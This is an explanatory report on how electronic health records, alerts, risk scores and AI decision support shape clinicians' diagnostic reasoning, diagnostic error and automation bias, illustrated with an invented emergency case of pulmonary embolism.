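# How electronic records, alerts and decision support change diagnosis and clinical error

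## How clinicians reach a diagnosis and which computer tools they use

Diagnosis means finding out what explains a patient's symptoms. A clinician takes a history, examines the patient, orders tests and settles on an explanation firm enough to treat. Much of this work now happens on a computer, where clinicians spend up to half of their day, according to the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). The main system they use is the electronic health record, which stores a patient's notes, results, orders and messages. Decision support is software that gives a clinician advice about a particular patient. It ranges from a simple rule to a language model, an AI system that reads and writes text. Human-factors researchers study how people work with their tools in the places where they use them. In medicine, they ask how records and decision support change clinicians' reasoning and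 which errors these tools prevent or introduce.

### From triage note to diagnosis

Breathlessness was the main complaint in 6.9% of adult emergency visits in the Swedish region of Halland, according to *A novel interpretable deep learning model for diagnosis* (2024). Heart failure, pneumonia, asthma and pulmonary embolism (a blood clot lodged in the arteries of the lung) can all cause it, and they need different treatment.

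In an invented case, a 71-year-old woman with known heart failure arrives at an emergency department short of breath. The triage nurse measures her pulse at 104 and enters "heart failure, short of breath" as the reason for the visit. The doctor reads that line before meeting her, then opens the record and finds an old heart ultrasound, a list of diuretics and two earlier admissions for fluid on the lungs, all of which fit heart failure. The doctor does not open a scanned letter from another hospital about a knee replacement she had three weeks earlier.

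The doctor orders a diuretic. The record system shows an alert, an automatic warning or reminder, that the patient's potassium was low last week. The alert is correct and useful, but unrelated to why she is breathless. An hour later she is no better. The doctor asks again about the past month, and she mentions the knee.

The doctor now calculates a risk score, using a formula that turns a few findings into a level of risk. The simplified revised Geneva score for pulmonary embolism gives the patient one point for being over 65, two for a pulse of 95 or more and one for recent surgery. A score of three or more means an embolism is likely, and she has four. The doctor also types a summary into a language model and asks what else could explain the findings. Embolism is first on the list it returns. An hour earlier, the summary would have left out the operation, and the list might have been different.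 Image-reading software then marks a probable clot on the patient's CT scan, and a radiologist confirms it.

A score like this could be used earlier, at triage. *Implementation of Revised Simplified Geneva Score in Triage Nurse Evaluation* (2025) examined this use. Under the ordinary five-level priority system, patients with a confirmed embolism had seen a doctor no sooner than other patients.

### How clinicians form and test hypotheses

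Clinicians usually form a few hypotheses early and look for findings that would separate them, rather than collecting all the facts before they reason. The dominant account of this process is dual-process theory, which Sánchez (2026) summarises in *Augmentation or erosion?*. It describes a fast, intuitive mode, in which clinicians recognise patterns, and a slow, analytical mode, in which they work out what a hypothesis predicts and check it. Experts move between the two.

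Clinicians recognize a disease by drawing on illness scripts, which are remembered outlines of who tends to get it, what goes wrong in the body and how it shows. The script for pulmonary embolism includes recent surgery or long immobility, a clot that travels from the leg to the lung, and sudden breathlessness with a fast pulse. When a patient matches the script, the clinician thinks of the disease almost at once. Much of this process is quick and partly unconscious, so clinicians cannot fully report it. Researchers have therefore turned to indirect measures, such as the eye movements recorded in *Selective processing of clinical information related to correct and incorrect diagnoses* (2024).

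Working memory limits the slow mode. According to AHRQ, it can hold five to nine pieces of information, and a person can critically analyse only about four of them at a time. Cognitive load is the demand a task makes on this limited memory and attention. Some of the load comes from the task itself, such as interpreting an electrocardiogram. Some comes from outside the task. In AHRQ's example, a hospital doctor is admitting a patient with presumed heart failure while unrelated alerts and nurses' messages about other patients keep arriving. AHRQ judges that high load probably reduces diagnostic accuracy, but calls for more research on the causal pathway.

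Two reasoning errors recur in this field. Anchoring is giving too much weight to the first diagnosis or piece of information a clinician encounters. Premature closure is when a clinician stops considering other diagnoses before the evidence justifies it. In the invented case, the triage line was the anchor, and premature closure would have meant admitting the woman for heart failure without considering other diagnoses.

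Researchers examined records from 2011 to 2018 of patients with heart failure who came to US Veterans Affairs emergency departments short of breath. When the triage reason mentioned heart failure, doctors were one-third less likely to test for pulmonary embolism, according to UCLA Health's *"Anchoring bias" can delay testing and diagnosis by physicians for deadly conditions*. Yet embolism was found within 30 days equally often in both groups, so the lower rate of testing does not seem to have reflected a lower risk. The study was observational, however, and JournalFeed, a digest of emergency-medicine research, points out that the groups differed in other ways. For example, 25.5% of one group and 43.6% of the other had been in hospital before with worsening heart failure. JournalFeed also notes that nobody knows why triage staff mentioned heart failure for only some patients.

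The case reviews in *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* (Marx, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) include a patient whose doctors had paused a blood thinner. Three days later the patient had sharp chest pain on breathing in. The team suspected pneumonia, saw nothing on the chest X-ray and decided to observe. Later that day the patient fainted, and a scan showed clots in both lungs. In another case, the team wrongly attributed a night of falling blood pressure to a suspected embolism, when the patient had necrotising fasciitis, a fast-spreading infection of the soft tissue. A reminder to consider embolism would have helped the first patient but might have made things worse for the second.

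Hartigan, Brooks and colleagues (2020), in *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine*, describe the usual proposal for reducing diagnostic error, which is to train doctors to watch their own thinking and recognise situations that invite mistakes. They also concede that cognitive errors are hard to identify and equally hard to prevent. The case for such training relies on studies that attribute far more errors to faulty reasoning than to missing knowledge. *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias* (2020) cites an investigation of 100 diagnostic errors that attributed only about 3% to gaps in knowledge, but other researchers answer that biases are difficult to identify in retrospect and that the literature has underrated the role of knowledge. Sánchez argues that the two contribute to a comparable degree, and that interventions aimed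 only at bias have brought inconsistent benefit. Marx and colleagues found that the right diagnosis came to mind late or never in 40 of 52 patients with an error (77%). Either faulty reasoning or missing knowledge could explain that figure, and thinking longer does little for a doctor who does not know that an embolism can occur without chest pain.

### Diagnostic error: definitions, frequency and harm

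A diagnostic error is a missed, wrong or delayed diagnosis that clinicians could have avoided with the information available at the time. Definitions vary, and *Two decades of diagnostic safety research* (Khan, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) compares five. The one used here is closest to that of Singh and colleagues, who look for a missed opportunity given the evidence the clinicians had. Graber and colleagues judge in hindsight and count a diagnosis as wrong if it was made before the correct one. The US National Academies' 2015 definition also includes failure to communicate the diagnosis to the patient.

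The choice of definition affects which cases count as errors. If the breathless woman had had no operation, a normal pulse and swollen ankles, and the team had treated her for heart failure for a day before any sign of a clot appeared, that would be an error under Graber's definition but probably not under Singh's. If the team had instead found the clot within the hour but never told her, it would be an error only under the National Academies' definition and a later AHRQ definition that borrows from it. Some researchers now avoid the word "error". *Diagnostic Discrepancies Between Emergency Department Assessment and Internal Medicine Discharge Diagnosis* (2026) measures mismatches between the two diagnoses in its title, on the ground that "error" is hard to define.

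Most estimates of how often diagnostic errors occur come from chart review, in which trained clinicians reread past patients' records and judge whether someone missed a chance to make the right diagnosis. Dalal and colleagues did this for 675 of 9,147 general medical admissions at a Boston teaching hospital. They included every patient who moved to intensive care a day or more after admission, but only 2.5% of those at low risk, according to BMJ Group's *Most preventable, underscoring need for new approaches to surveillance, say researchers*. They then weighted the results to represent the whole group and estimated that harmful diagnostic errors occurred in 7.2% of admissions (95% confidence interval 4.7 to 9.8).

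Marx and colleagues reviewed 347 randomly ordered patients from five Swiss hospitals and found errors in 15% and harmful errors in 12%. They used a broader definition, which included missed opportunities even when no final diagnosis was reached. The count also depended on judgement. The two reviewers independently agreed that there was an error in only 18 patients, and most of the others were counted after discussion.

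*Just how many diagnostic errors and harms are out there, really?* (Newman-Toker, 2025) gives diagnostic error rates of 5.2% for emergency visits and 6.3% in primary care. The emergency figures are the most disputed. A 2022 federal report suggested that US emergency departments misdiagnose more than 7.4 million patients a year, but *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home* (2025) notes that this total rests on four small studies from outside the US. Ten emergency-medicine organisations objected to the report's data and conclusions, according to *Online public response to emergency department diagnostic error report*.

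Chart review probably misses many diagnostic adverse events. Newman-Toker cites work at two hospitals in which following patients forward, with telephone calls, found 18 times as many as searching their records afterwards. Most studies also leave out the harm from false positives, when patients are tested and treated for a disease they do not have. This omission matters when judging whether a tool that prompts more testing does good.

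In *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA*, Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues (2023) give the best-known estimate of harm: 795,000 people a year in the United States die or become permanently disabled after a misdiagnosis, with a plausible range of 598,000 to 1,023,000. They multiplied the yearly number of cases of each dangerous disease by published rates of error and harm. For example, venous thromboembolism, the family of clots that includes pulmonary embolism, has about 320,000 cases a year. A miss rate of 20.4%, compared with only 1.5% for heart attack, gives 65,000 missed cases, and a serious-harm rate of 10.9% of all cases gives 35,000 people dead or disabled. The results for vascular events, infections and cancers added up to about 603,000. The researchers divided this by 0.758, the share of all serious harm that these three groups account for in clinical studies.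 Newman-Toker has since raised the total to about 909,000, using newer data on the number of visits.

The harm rate is the weakest part of the estimate. Marang-van de Mheen, Thomas and Graber (2023), in *How safe is the diagnostic process in healthcare?*, point out that it is based on 374 serious harms among 1,216 errors in five studies. Two of those studies asked doctors to recall an error, and doctors are more likely to remember the errors that ended in disaster. Marang-van de Mheen and colleagues also doubt that missing a secondary diagnosis does as much damage as missing the main one. Counting only main diagnoses lowers the total to 549,000, which they think is probably closer to the truth, so half a million is the safer figure. They would say that errors contributed to these harms, not that errors caused them.

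### The tools

The tools differ in how much of the reasoning they take over. The table runs from least to most.

| Tool | What it supplies | What the clinician still does |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic health record | Notes, results and messages, in a layout that makes some easier to find than others | All of the reasoning |
| Order entry | Menus and preset bundles of tests and drugs | Decides what to look for and how to treat |
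| Alert | One fact or rule, at a moment the software determines | Judges whether it matters for this patient |
| Differential-diagnosis program | A list of diseases that fit the findings entered | Chooses the findings and weighs the list |
| Risk score | A level of risk for one disease or event | Thinks of the disease and acts on the number |
| Image-reading AI | Marks or a verdict on a scan or photograph | Accepts or rejects it and fits it to the case |
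| Language model | Hypotheses, reasons, next steps and draft notes, from ordinary text | Provides the text and checks the answer |

The order is approximate, and hospitals combine the tools. For example, a sepsis risk score that runs in the background and triggers an alert belongs in two rows.

Computer diagnosis predates the widespread use of electronic records. A system for abdominal pain went into use at the University of Leeds in 1971 and reached the right diagnosis in 91.8% of cases, against 79.6% for the clinicians. In the same decade, a group at the University of Pittsburgh built INTERNIST-I to capture the expertise of one physician, Jack Myers. It led to Quick Medical Reference, a differential-diagnosis program that researchers later tested in experiments with doctors. Massachusetts General Hospital released DXplain in 1986. The clinician enters signs, symptoms and laboratory results,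 and the program returns a ranked list of diseases with the evidence for each. Programs of this generation were mostly separate from the doctor's other work, so a doctor had to stop, open the program and type in findings that were often already on file elsewhere.

In the United States, a 2009 law pushed hospitals towards electronic records, which could also show doctors advice they had not asked for. Risk scores moved from paper to websites and phones. MDCalc, a free collection of medical calculators, opened in 2005, and by 2017 a survey estimated that 65% of fully qualified US hospital and clinic doctors used it regularly. Image-reading AI and language models learned from data instead of relying on hand-written rules. With language models, doctors can also, at least in principle, paste in a whole note instead of retyping the patient's details.

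### The person, the tool and the work

A laboratory analyser produces a number for the clinician to interpret, whereas newer tools produce the interpretation themselves. Sánchez observes that this interpretation enters the clinician's deliberation directly, so a tool's accuracy alone cannot show whether diagnosis improves. Human-factors researchers therefore study the person, the tool and the work together, including when in the case a doctor opens the tool, how many other patients are waiting, and how long it takes to check an answer. They also study automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself, and screen layout, such as where a scanned letter about a knee operation appears. AHRQ's *Defining Diagnostic Errors and Diagnostic Performance* similarly calls for measurement to cover teams, systems and patients as well as the individual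 clinician's reasoning.

Khan and colleagues found that few studies had applied rigorous human-factors or cognitive-science methods to designing interfaces or support for clinicians' thinking. They also found that most research on how clinicians think had been done in experiments and simulations rather than on wards.

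## Human-factors theory of why a helpful tool can cause new errors

Most research on over-reliance, which means following a tool when it is wrong, comes from aviation and process control (the running of chemical plants and power stations). Researchers in both fields found that a device could reduce total errors while causing some that people would not have made without it. Medical researchers adopted their explanations and terms, although diagnosing a patient differs from monitoring instruments.

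### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how computer control changes the work of plant operators. Designers who regard people as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operators. These designers also expect the operators to watch the computer and take over when it fails.

People are bad at both monitoring an automated system and taking over from it. Vigilance experiments showed that even a highly motivated person can effectively watch a display for only about half an hour if very little happens on it. Making operators keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Taking over is hard because manual skills fade without use and operators need time to build up a picture of the plant's current state. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their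 shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who suddenly has to step in has no such picture, and usually has to do so because something unusual has gone wrong.

Bainbridge also pointed out a logical problem with asking operators to check a computer's decisions when the computer was installed because it makes those decisions better than they do. If their judgement was too poor to make the decisions, it is unclear on what grounds they could reject one. Bainbridge proposed that, where people must check the details, the computer should make decisions using methods and at a pace they can follow, even if this is technically less efficient.

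Most decision support in medicine advises a doctor who still has to act, so the doctor is more involved than Bainbridge's operator. But some of the ironies still apply. Bainbridge argued that automation can make the difficult parts of a job harder by taking away the easy parts, and that people who follow advice get no practice in working things out. A junior doctor who always starts from a language model's list of diagnoses gets little practice in making one, and needs that skill most when the list is wrong.

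People can also rely on a tool too little. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and automation*, distinguished misuse of automation, which is over-reliance, from disuse, which is neglecting a tool that would help. They attributed disuse mostly to false alarms, which are common when designers set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the condition is. They also argued that "abuse", their term for automating a task without regard for the effect on people's performance, can promote both misuse and disuse. The same doctor might dismiss a drug alert without reading it, which is disuse, and accept a risk score without checking it, which is misuse.

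### Commission and omission errors

*Why Are People's Decisions Sometimes Worse with Computer Support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) traces the phrase "automation bias" to a study by Mosier and colleagues of pilots in a simulated flight. The pilots made commission errors, in which they followed wrong advice from the tool, and omission errors, in which they missed a problem because the tool did not point it out.

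Omission errors might just be ordinary inattention, which would occur without a computer too. Mosier's collaborator Linda Skitka tested this in an experiment with 80 students, described in *Automation*, a report to NASA. In a simplified flying task, the students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. They also pressed buttons at 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half of them had an aid that announced events and told them what to do, but it failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction at six others. Skitka had told these students that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

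The students with the aid responded correctly to 88.67 events on average, against 83.68 for those without it. This net gain of five combines a gain of about 11 on the 88 events where the aid was right with a loss of about six on the 12 where it failed. Aided students missed 2.44 of the six events the aid failed to announce, against 0.18 for unaided students, and followed 3.92 of its six wrong instructions. If people had kept behaving the same way, the aid would have stopped raising the average score once it failed on about one event in five. The true threshold may be higher, because the aid seems to have failed on unusually easy events. Unaided students got nearly all of those 12 right but only 82% of the others.

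Skitka's second experiment suggests that omission and commission errors have partly different causes. Adding a second crew member affected neither, nor did telling participants that they must verify what the aid told them. Explaining both kinds of error beforehand lowered commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but left omission errors unchanged. This makes some sense, because people can remind themselves to doubt the aid's instructions but have nothing to doubt when an announcement is missing.

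Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, found both errors in a medical task. They asked 120 Australian medical students in their last two years to prescribe for patients in nine written scenarios on a simulated system. The drug list in each scenario included one drug that was dangerous for that patient. The table gives the share of scenarios in which students made each error.

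| Alerts | Dangerous drug missed | Safe drug withheld |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 7% |
| Correct | 8% | 5% |
| Wrong: silent on the dangerous drug, warning about a safe one | 78% | 64% |

The students could look up any drug in a standard reference from the prescribing screen. But they were not yet doctors, and without alerts they missed about half of the dangerous drugs, so the effect may be a different size in experienced prescribers.

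Alberdi and colleagues add a distinction from Meyer, another human-factors researcher, between compliance, which is acting on a warning, and reliance, which is relaxing when there is no warning. Most authors use "reliance" for both. Undue compliance leads to commission errors and undue reliance to omission errors. In the invented case of the breathless woman, software marked a probable clot on her CT scan. If the mark had been false and the radiologist had accepted it, that would have been undue compliance. It would have been undue reliance if the software had marked nothing and the radiologist had therefore searched less carefully and missed a clot. Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019) write in *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* that automation bias is reportedly strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal.

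Alberdi and colleagues argue that "complacency" describes only some of the possible causes of omission errors. They had studied software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, the X-ray images used in breast screening. A reader may search the unmarked parts of an image less thoroughly, or search just as thoroughly but recall a patient for a moderately suspicious spot only if the software has marked it too. Other causes don't involve trust in the tool. Dismissing false marks leaves less time and attention for the rest of the image. When many marks on an image are obviously false, a reader may also dismiss the one true mark among them, so a cancer that the software found goes unreported. Telling readers to trust the software less would not prevent that error and might encourage it.

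Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) proposed an explanation of both complacency and automation bias based on attention. Complacency, meaning poor monitoring of a machine, appears when other tasks compete with the monitoring. They argued that automation bias depends on similar processes of attention and overlaps with complacency. On this account, an emergency doctor with nine patients should be at greater risk of both than a clinician with one patient and no interruptions.

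### Verification cost

The evidence from medicine does not fit that prediction well. In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) reviewed studies from several fields and found automation bias in people who had only one task. These tasks typically involved diagnosis rather than monitoring, and the tool's output was complex to check. Lyell and Coiera concluded that automation bias seems to be associated with the cognitive load of the decision, whether or not people are also doing other tasks. The evidence was thin because few studies had tested the effect statistically against a control condition.

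Verification cost is the time and effort needed to check whether a tool's advice is right. A mark on an image is usually easy to check, because the radiologist can look at the marked spot and judge it. Checking a proposed diagnosis can take as much work as making the diagnosis from scratch. If a language model had answered "worsening heart failure" for the breathless woman, the doctor would have had to consider what else could explain her symptoms, work out which findings would separate the possibilities, and notice that the summary left out her knee operation.

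Checking a tool for omission errors (what it leaves out) also takes more work than checking it for commission errors (what it wrongly reports). When AI reads a scan, checking a mark takes a glance, but checking that an unmarked scan is clear means reading the whole scan, as if there were no software. Similarly, a doctor can quickly rule out some of the suggestions on a list of diagnoses, but finding a disease that is missing from the list requires independent thought.

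Checking a tool's output takes time, which creates a conflict between safety and saving time. Bainbridge cites a study by Ephrath in which operators performed worse with a computer's help, because they still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work. A hospital that buys a tool to save time but requires staff to verify every output fully may get the same result. Staff are likely to respond by checking less.

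Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues tested part of this theory directly. Some of their scenarios contained six pieces of clinical information and others 17, and the researchers interrupted some students with a dose calculation. Neither the extra information nor the interruptions affected omission or commission errors. This is weak evidence against a simple link between load and automation bias. Without alerts, the error rate was 48% in the longer scenarios and 46% in the shorter ones, so the longer ones may not have been much harder. Adding information also doesn't necessarily make an alert harder to check, and the drug reference was equally easy to reach in both types of scenario.

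Making advice easier to check may not be enough to prevent these errors. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues cite experiments in which some people made commission errors even though they had looked at all the information that contradicted the advice, an effect known as "looking but not seeing".

### The arithmetic of reliance

Whether a tool helps depends on how often it is right, how often the clinician is right, and what the clinician does when they disagree. Two rates describe the last of these. The adoption rate applies to cases where the clinician was wrong and the tool right, and is the share in which the clinician switched to the tool's answer. The resistance rate applies to cases where the clinician was right and the tool wrong, and is the share in which the clinician kept the right answer. Then:

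accuracy with the tool = share where both are right + (share where only the tool is right × adoption rate) + (share where only the clinician is right × resistance rate)

The formula assumes that cases both get right stay right and cases both get wrong stay wrong.

If a clinician is right in 70% of cases and a tool in 85%, and their errors are independent, both are right in 59.5% of cases (0.70 × 0.85), only the tool in 25.5%, only the clinician in 10.5% and neither in 4.5%. Suppose the clinician accepts the tool's answer in 65% of the cases where only the tool is right (the adoption rate) and keeps their own answer in 65% of the cases where only they are right (the resistance rate). Accuracy with the tool is then 59.5 + 16.6 + 6.8, or about 83%. A more deferential clinician, with an adoption rate of 0.9 and a resistance rate of 0.3, reaches 59.5 + 23.0 + 3.2, or about 86%.

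If the tool is right in only 60% of cases, both the tool and the clinician are right in 42% of cases, only the tool in 18% and only the clinician in 28%. This reverses the ranking of the two habits.

| How the clinician treats disagreement | Tool right in 85% | Tool right in 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the tool | 70% | 70% |
| Adoption 0.65, resistance 0.65 | 83% | 72% |
| Adoption 0.9, resistance 0.3 | 86% | 67% |
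| Always follows the tool | 85% | 60% |
| Always picks the right answer of the two | 95.5% | 88% |

Whether deference helps or harms thus depends on the tool's accuracy. For this clinician, deferring is the better of the two habits when the tool is right in more than about 77% of cases. When the tool is right in fewer than about 64% of cases, deferring is worse than having no tool.

The last row shows how much both habits leave unused. A clinician who switched in a random 65% of disagreements would have an adoption rate of 0.65 and a resistance rate of 0.35, which add up to 1. A total above 1 reflects some ability to tell good advice from bad. The deferential clinician's rates of 0.9 and 0.3 add up to 1.2, while the other clinician's rates of 0.65 and 0.65 add up to 1.3. The deferential clinician is therefore slightly worse at judging the tool's advice, but still does better with the good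 tool. Making clinicians more or less trusting mostly raises one rate and lowers the other. To raise both, clinicians need some way to recognise a wrong answer, so the effort of checking advice matters here too.

The formula's assumptions do not hold exactly in practice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured adoption and resistance rates of about 0.65 each across 736 decisions by doctors answering questions about skin disease. From their counts, the formula gives an accuracy of 83.4% with the tool, but the actual figure was 82.6%. The gap comes from six decisions in which the doctor and the model were both right and the doctor then changed to a wrong answer. The doctors' and model's errors were also not independent. The model was right in 91% of the decisions that doctors got right unaided, but in only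 80% of those they got wrong. A tool that tends to fail on the same cases as its users can correct fewer of their errors.

A tool is also more accurate for some patients than for others, and clinicians may not know which. Suppose that a tool is right in 85% of all cases but in only 60% of an uncommon kind. Clinicians who learned to defer to it on ordinary patients would be more accurate on average, but their accuracy in the uncommon cases would fall from 70% to 67%. Alberdi and colleagues describe this possibility as a transfer of risk between patients. An aid could reduce the risk for the average patient but increase it for the average patient of a certain age or ethnic group.

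### Bias or sensible use of evidence

Researchers disagree about whether following a usually correct tool should be called a bias. Those who think it often shouldn't can point to the arithmetic above, where the clinician who defers to the tool makes fewer errors with the better one. Anyone who takes advice seriously will sometimes follow wrong advice, so an experimenter who looks only at the cases where the tool was wrong will always find people who seem too trusting.

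Alberdi and colleagues make this argument about omission errors, under the name "normative reliance". If a tool finds most problems, then its flagging nothing is evidence that there is no problem. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a clot on a scan at 20% before reading it, and the software marks 90% of scans with a clot and 10% of those without. If it marks nothing, the chance falls to about 3%. Looking less hard at that scan saves attention for others, although 3% may still be too high for a disease that can kill.

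Becoming stricter can be reasonable too. A breast-screening programme can recall only a limited number of women for further tests. If software prompts extra recalls, readers have to raise their threshold to keep the total manageable. They will then miss some cancers that they would have caught without the software, but miss fewer overall. Alberdi and colleagues also cite Moray, who objected that to speak of "complacency" is to blame operators for faults in the tools, and Wickens and Dixon, who argued that people knowingly depend on imperfect aids to save effort for other work.

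The case for calling it a bias rests largely on experiments like Skitka's. The students there knew that the gauges, which were on the same screen, were always right and that the aid was not, so following the aid against a gauge could not be a sensible weighing of evidence. They also underestimated the aid on average. It announced 94% of events, but they put the figure at about 81%, which gave them good reason to keep watching the gauges. If they had been saving effort for other work, they should have done better at the joystick tracking task, but they did no better than students without the aid. A short explanation of the two errors was enough to reduce one of them, which suggests that people had not been following a considered policy.

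For that task, the case for bias is convincing, at least for commission errors. It is weaker for diagnosis, where doctors have no equivalent of a gauge that is always right. A doctor who disagrees with a tool may be right to defer to it, since both the doctor's judgement and the tool's advice are fallible. The prescribing experiment falls somewhere between the two. Students could find the correct answer to each question in the drug reference, which the researchers had told them always to consult. But the researchers had also told them that the alerts were highly accurate, although the alerts were wrong in half of the scenarios that had them. Some of the students' errors therefore reflect what they had been told about the system.

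Sánchez describes sensible reliance in a clinic as forming hypotheses before consulting the system, treating its output as one piece of evidence and investigating any disagreement. At the other extreme, the clinician anchors on the output and defers to the system in any disagreement. These descriptions are idealised, and nobody has sorted real clinicians into the two groups.

Chanda and colleagues suggest that automation bias would appear as a high adoption rate with a resistance rate near zero. That pattern would not settle the dispute, because sensible use of the tool can also produce it. In the example above, when the 85% accurate tool and the 70% accurate clinician disagree and exactly one of them is right, it is the tool 71% of the time. A clinician who cannot tell good advice from bad should therefore always follow the tool, which would produce an adoption rate of 1 and a resistance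 rate of 0.

Researchers could learn more by changing the tool's accuracy. Clinicians who treat advice as evidence should defer less to a tool that is right in 60% of cases than to one that is right in 85%, once they have had a fair chance to learn the difference. If they defer equally to both, they are not weighing the evidence. Researchers could also make the advice almost effortless to check by placing the decisive finding next to it. Any errors this eliminated would have come from clinicians saving effort, which may be sensible on a busy shift. Another explanation would be needed for errors that remained, as in the experiments on looking but not seeing.

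Neither test would show that the machine itself matters. To show that, researchers have to give clinicians identical advice, attribute it to either a computer or a colleague, and make sure the clinicians believe both sources are equally accurate. If clinicians deferred more to the computer, they would have a bias towards automation in particular, whereas equal deference would mean the problem is how people take advice from anyone.

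## How electronic records change what clinicians ask, read and write

Experiments on automation bias usually involve a tool that gives advice. An electronic health record can affect a diagnosis without giving any, because its layout influences which questions a doctor asks, which old findings the doctor sees and what the next doctor reads. Researchers study these effects mainly by observing clinicians as they use the record. Video shows when a doctor turns from the patient to the computer. Usage logs show which pages someone opened, but not what they took in. Eye-trackers record where people look and for how long, though a long look can mean either interest or confusion. Some researchers also ask clinicians to think aloud, which reveals their reasoning but may change how they work.

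### From stories to separate items

Patel and colleagues' *Impact of a computer-based patient record system* (2000) reports three linked studies that began in a diabetes clinic. The first compared how doctors organised information in paper and computer records. In the second, the researchers also filmed whole consultations to see how doctor, patient and computer interacted. In the third, they interviewed doctors about the computer record and automatically logged the cases those doctors entered.

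The paper records were narratives, whereas the computer records consisted of discrete items. The computer records' structure influenced the conversation between doctor and patient, and therefore what information the doctor collected.

Suppose a man with diabetes starts having low blood sugar after he moves to night shifts and begins eating his main meal at 3 a.m. A narrative note records these events in order and suggests how one led to another. A form with separate fields for insulin dose, diet and blood sugar can hold the same facts but lose the connection between them. A doctor filling in the form may never ask what changed at work, because the form has no field for the answer. Sequence and cause are a large part of an illness script, so losing them could make a disease harder to recognise. This effect on recognition is an inference, because Patel and colleagues reported changes in how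 doctors gathered and organised information, not in how often they were right.

Ventres, Kooienga and colleagues saw something similar in four primary-care offices in the US Pacific Northwest, where they observed for about 80 hours and filmed 29 visits (*Physicians, Patients, and the Electronic Health Record*, 2006). For minor problems such as colds and urinary infections, medical assistants loaded a template into the record before the doctor came in. The doctor then clicked through the history, examination, assessment and plan. Patients thought this suited a simple complaint, but the templates left no room for patients' own stories and were little help with patients who had several problems or chronic ones. Choosing a template in advance may also anchor the doctor's thinking, since someone has in effect named the type of illness before the doctor has asked a question.

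The computer also changed the start of the visit. Only one of the 24 clinicians reviewed all the day's charts beforehand. Most greeted the patient briefly, walked straight to the monitor and read while the patient waited in silence or began explaining the problem. *Digital technology in medical visits*, a review of research on doctor-patient communication, describes work on this "dilemma of attention" by Swinglehurst and colleagues in British general practice. When the record was open, prompts and alerts interrupted doctors while they were trying to listen.

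Ventres and colleagues distinguished three groups of clinicians: those who let the computer guide their questions, those who followed the patient's account, and those who alternated between the two. They also cited evidence that how much an interview is driven by data-gathering depends more on the doctor's style than on the computer alone. A form may therefore narrow questions most for doctors who already tended to work through a checklist.

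### What clinicians read, and what they skip

Clinicians spend about 30% to 40% of their time in the record system on chart review, or reading old records, according to *Physicians’ use of a digital tool with information views*. They visit 6.3 screens per patient on average and often go back and forth to compare sections. Much of what they need is in free text, and they can't read all of the text for a patient with a long history. In *Documenting Diagnosis*, a brief for AHRQ, Miller, Biro and colleagues (2024) estimate that about 80% of the data in a record is unstructured, including images and recordings as well as notes.

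Clinicians choose which parts of a record to read. *Clinicians’ reasoning as reflected in electronic clinical note-entry and reading/retrieval* (Colicchio and Cimino, 2019) reviewed 23 studies, 12 of which examined how people find and read notes. Clinicians read the "assessment and plan" section most, where the previous author states what is wrong and what to do about it. What they read also depended on outside prompts, their goals and what they already knew about the patient.

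Reading the conclusion first is a sensible way to save time, but it means a doctor often sees a colleague's diagnosis before the findings behind it, or without ever seeing them. In the invented case of the breathless woman, the assessments from her two earlier admissions would both have been "heart failure". Her knee operation was recorded in a scanned letter, which had no assessment section and might not have been found by a text search.

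Selective reading does not necessarily lead to error, though. In *Selective processing of clinical information related to correct and incorrect diagnoses*, 19 Dutch residents (doctors in specialist training) wore an eye-tracker while they diagnosed 12 written cases. Each case included a provisional diagnosis, supposedly from a colleague, which was correct half the time. The residents diagnosed 57% of cases correctly when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was incorrect.

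Residents misled by a wrong suggestion still looked at the findings that pointed to the right diagnosis. They spent 3.9 seconds on them on average, about as long as residents given a correct suggestion. This resembles the "looking but not seeing" found in experiments with automated advice. Residents who overcame a wrong suggestion spent 6.3 seconds on these findings. However, residents overcame a wrong suggestion in only 22 answers, and they may have looked longer because they had noticed that something didn't fit. The residents' confidence averaged between 64% and 67% whether they were right or wrong.

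The experiment put the whole case on one screen, which real records almost never allow. It shows that people can discount a finding in front of them, but not how often they miss one that is several clicks away.

### A triage label and the tests that followed

It is harder to find out whether an early label misleads doctors treating real patients. Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023) tried to do so in *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, the Veterans Affairs study of breathless patients with heart failure. The triage entry mentioned heart failure in 4.1% of 108,019 visits.

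After adjusting for measured differences between the patients, Ly and colleagues found that doctors tested 8.8% of patients with the label and 13.4% of those without it for pulmonary embolism. When doctors did test patients with the label, they started 15.5 minutes later. They were also more likely to order a blood test that helps to detect heart failure for these patients (78.0% against 71.1%). The label seems to have redirected the investigation towards heart failure, as we would expect from anchoring.

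The study by Ly and colleagues is better evidence than a vignette study that anchoring happens in practice, because it examined ordinary decisions by doctors who were not taking part in an experiment. Researchers can make the wrong answer in a vignette as tempting as they need, and the doctor reading it has no other patients waiting and no patient who might die. Ly and colleagues compared each doctor's labelled patients with the same doctor's other patients, so a general habit of ordering few scans could not explain the result. They could also check whether labelled patients had fewer embolisms, which would have justified the lower rate of testing.

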